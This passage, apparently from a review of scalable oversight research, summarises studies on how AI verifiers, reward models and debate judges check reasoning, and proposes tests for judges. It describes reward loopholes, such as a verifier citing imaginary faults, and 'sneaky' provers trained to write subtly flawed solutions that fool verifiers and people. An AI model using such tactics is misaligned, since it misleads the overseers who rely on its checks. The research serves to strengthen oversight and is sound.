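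*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found a similar weakness in two process reward models. Both reliably ignored changes of style, as they should. But the Qwen model caught some invented reasoning while failing to penalise solutions to a different question, and the Skywork model did the reverse. The study suggests that such models may mainly detect text that sounds like reasoning.

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to whether to trust it. *EST-PRM* (2026) took 4,687 solutions to 1,000 problems and changed their structure without changing whether they were correct. Across five families of process reward model, the most accurate on ordinary solutions were not consistently the most robust to these changes.

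### Tracking what each step depends on

A verifier could do better if it knew which earlier steps each step uses. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it.

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. The model checks the step's calculations on their own, then checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
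3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step is fine in itself but rests on a faulty one, the program marks it as having inherited an error.

The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in solutions with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps with an inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|
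| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

When an opponent exposes one mistake in an argument, the judge has to know whether the conclusion depends on the faulty step. An argument that needs every step fails at the first wrong one, whether or not later steps inherit the error. But many arguments contain steps that the conclusion doesn't need, and the judge can identify these by following the links between the steps and the conclusion.

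The method rejects more correct work. On entirely correct solutions, Llama passed 98.6% of steps when it saw the whole solution and 94.7% when it saw only the premises. If its mistakes were independent and one objection were enough for rejection, a correct ten-step solution would pass about 87% of the time when Llama saw all of it and 58% when it saw only the premises. The test labels came from another AI model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 71 and disagreed with five of the error labels.

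Errors that GPT-4o had planted in correct solutions were easier to find than natural ones. For example, when GPT-4o judged school mathematics from the premises alone, it judged 87% of the steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65% in solutions with natural errors. A test that uses only planted errors may therefore make a judge look better than it is.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that carries errors forward in another way. ARES checks each claim using only the claims that have already passed. It keeps an uncertain claim in some runs and drops it from others, so a claim that the checker rates 70% likely to follow stays in 70% of the runs. Later claims get their average score over all the runs.

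In one logic puzzle, a solution derives SG from AZ using a rule that doesn't exist. The next step derives C6 from SG using a real rule. A model that judged the whole solution at once gave this second step a perfect score, because the rule was real and SG had already appeared in the solution. ARES gave the step a score of zero because SG had never passed verification.

On artificial puzzles of this kind, ARES kept an F1 score of at least 89% even with 50 steps, while the other methods fell to 30–40%. It had little advantage on natural reasoning. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, it scored 0.640 on one dataset, where an ordinary model judge scored 0.643, and 0.708 on another, where the next best method scored 0.699. You et al. point out that errors in natural datasets rarely spread far, and that annotators don't always label the later steps.

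ARES's mathematical guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. For a ten-step argument, 265 runs are enough to bring all ten scores within 0.1 of their true averages with 90% probability. Those averages still depend on the checker's judgement, so if the checker fills in missing premises, more runs won't correct the resulting error.

Like argument maps, both methods can also miss a change of meaning or a contradiction between distant claims.

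### Checking the judge's reasons

Another approach is to train a verifier on verdicts about whole arguments. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed or didn't address the problem. The verifier read a proof, described any faults and gave a score s′. It received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score.

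This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step is wrong. A verifier that gives it 0 for an imaginary fault in the seventh step still earns the full reward. Training would then produce a judge that scores accurately but gives explanations an honest solver couldn't use to fix anything.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They trained it on examples of the verifier's explanations that mathematicians had marked. They then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so reporting an imaginary fault could now earn nothing. The average mark for the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the marks came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so some of the rise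 could be the verifier learning what the meta-verifier marks highly.

The loophole is probably wider outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models choosing the better of two replies often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons. On a standard set of mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. A debate judge usually has only two options, so will often be right by luck.

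The verifier then helped train a model to write proofs. When asked to assess its own proof, this model tended to rate it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. The model could still receive a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rated the proof as worthless, but it received nothing if it rated the proof as perfect. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians confirmed the results.

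As the proofs got harder, the team replaced human markers with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. If none was confirmed, the proof counted as correct. In the competitions, the proofs for the problems the system fully solved passed all 64 checks. If each check independently had a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 cases. But the checks came from one model, so if it always misses a certain kind of flaw, all 64 checks will miss it. The procedure would then label an obfuscated argument with that kind of flaw as sound and use it to train the next verifier.

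A critic trained only to be useful to a solver may not learn to judge whether solutions are right. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics whose reward depended on whether a solver's second attempt, made after reading the criticism, was right. Some critics became too cautious and left wrong answers alone, while others pushed solvers to change right ones. None got better at judging both right and wrong solutions. Xi and colleagues fixed this by first rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, checked against known answers, and only then for helping the solver. On competition-style mathematics, a small critic trained this way gave the right verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best earlier method. A debate critic rewarded only for winning has even less incentive to tell the judge when a solution is right.

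### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

A supervisor can also change the arguments to suit the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this after finding that a model rewarded only for right answers to school mathematics questions became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

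The researchers then trained two models from the GPT-4 family together, a prover and a verifier. The verifier was typically about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computation used to train it. Each round had two phases.

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.

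Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. This is encouraging because people benefited even though the prover had trained only with a small model. The training worked poorly when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size and when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

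The sneaky solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to being mostly sound with one subtle flaw, such as turning the words of a problem into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 rated short pieces of these solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest rating stayed very low. A judge that averaged its impressions of the steps would therefore have been increasingly likely to approve the flawed solutions. People also became worse at spotting the later flaws, though that result came from a pilot study with design problems.

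Each of these flaws was still in one place, where an opponent could point to it. The experiment doesn't show whether a sneaky prover would learn to write flawed arguments in which no single step is false. It also counted any solution with the right final answer as correct, so a helpful prover could earn a reward for a bad argument.

Making the model's solutions easy to check lowered its accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on answers, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid this loss by using two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The second model must keep the first one's answer.

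In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Accuracy was only 22.3% in a version of the original game with the same small models, but Kim and Lee say this may be partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Splitting the job creates a different risk, because the solver is still wrong 43% of the time and the second model has to present those answers too. Kim and Lee reverse the reward in these cases, so the model earns less reward when its rewrite of a wrong answer convinces the verifier. This requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, the same training would teach the model to write a clear justification for any answer it received, right or wrong.

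### Judges trained on debates

Verifiers of this kind read one solution at a time. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training a judge on debates over questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judge was trained on the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and its verdicts were used to train the debaters.

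On 500 new questions, training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which saw only the questions and the possible answers, stayed at about 67% despite similar training, so the first judge had learned something about reading arguments and not just become better at guessing. It was also swayed less when one debater was stronger than the other, though the stronger debater still had a considerable advantage. Its accuracy did not clearly improve as both debaters got stronger.

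The plan behind this work also lets a judge leave a debate undecided when neither side has made a complete case. That could help with obfuscated arguments, because the judge would no longer have to choose between two arguments it can't check. The experiment did not include this option.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained their judge on human verdicts from two earlier studies instead of on correct answers. They wanted to reduce GPT-4 Turbo's overconfidence and its tendency to agree with a lone consultant, which it did 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. Training made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic. The debaters then trained against this fixed judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants did not produce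 a similar improvement.

In that study, most of debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants' arguments side by side, even though neither consultant had answered the other, so much of the advantage came from seeing both cases. A judge trained on human verdicts may also learn human mistakes, including any tendency to accept a smooth argument with a missing premise.

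Both studies used stories that the judge couldn't read, so the judge may have improved mainly at weighing quotations. Neither study measured whether the judge got better at noticing when an argument's premises don't support its conclusion.

### Teaching people to spot fallacies

Human judges need training as well. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a language-model tutor that discusses a fallacious argument with a student who defends it. The arguments come from American presidential debates.

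The tutor uses Toulmin's scheme of claim, data and warrant to find the weak part of the student's argument. In one example, a student thinks a candidate is unsuitable because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The unstated warrant is that a friend's scandals show that the candidate is incompetent. At each turn, the tutor chooses the first of these responses that applies.

1. If the student asks what is wrong with the argument, the tutor explains.
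2. If the student's claim has no evidence, the tutor asks for some.
3. If the evidence has no clear connection to the claim, the tutor questions the assumption.
4. If the argument is complete but faulty, the tutor gives a counterargument.

The tutor also keeps a list of points already discussed, so the student can't keep repeating the same one. Shi and colleagues added this structure because an ordinary model taught badly. In a pilot study with simulated students, 53% of the conversations contained no explicit challenge to the student, and in 90% the tutor relied on a single strategy.

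Twenty people tried LFTutor and rated it above ordinary language models. The ratings suggest it is a better conversation partner, but they don't measure whether anyone became better at finding fallacies in new arguments. The detective-story experiment gives some reason to doubt that they did, since judges familiar with a manipulative tactic were no less susceptible to it. The lessons also contain only faulty arguments, so students might learn to suspect everything and, as judges, reject honest debaters.

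The third response is the most useful for debate judges. A reader finds a missing premise by asking what connects the evidence to the claim, and can do this without knowing the name of any fallacy.

### Testing a judge on whole arguments

A good test uses pairs of arguments that differ in only one dependency. The flawed proof about square roots can supply one such pair. Both versions show that the square root of n increases with n, then conclude that it grows without limit. Only the sound version adds that the square root of n is larger than any number M once n is larger than M². Every sentence in both versions is true, including the conclusion, so the judge can tell them apart only by asking whether the conclusion follows.

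The judge should get credit only if it accepts the sound version of an argument and rejects the flawed one. A judge that accepts everything then scores zero, and one that guesses at random on each version scores 25% on average.

1. Remove reasoning as well as adding bad reasoning. The verifiers in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* caught most circular arguments but missed at least half of those with a gap.
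2. Give some flawed arguments the right answer. The same verifiers did much worse on these, and a judge that only compares answers will pass them all.
3. Attach a sound argument to a slightly different question. One of the models in *Reward Under Attack* failed to penalise this.
4. Plant an error early and make every later step consistent with it. Judges that saw the whole solution recognised only 12% to 13% of inherited errors in the test by Mukherjee and colleagues. Ask the judge which conclusions still stand, as well as where the error is.
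5. Include natural errors, because planted ones are easier to find.
6. Include long, sound arguments, and reword or rearrange some of them. Checking steps in isolation made Llama reject more correct work, and the accuracy figures in *EST-PRM* did not predict which verifiers would cope with changes of structure.
7. Mark the judge's reasons separately from its verdict, using people or a model that played no part in its training. A verifier trained only on scores can earn full marks with imaginary faults, as Shao and colleagues recognised.
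8. Report results separately for problems that the judge can't solve alone. Committing to an answer first helped Zhou's stronger judges and hurt the weakest.
9. Train a model to fool the judge, then repeat the test with answers that neither model has seen. Zhou's judge looked better and better by its own pass rate while the answers stayed 80% wrong, and a panel of different judges did not solve the problem.
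10. Run the test with and without an opponent, and vary the strength of each side. The trained judge in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* still favoured the stronger debater, so a result from evenly matched debates may not hold when the dishonest side argues better.
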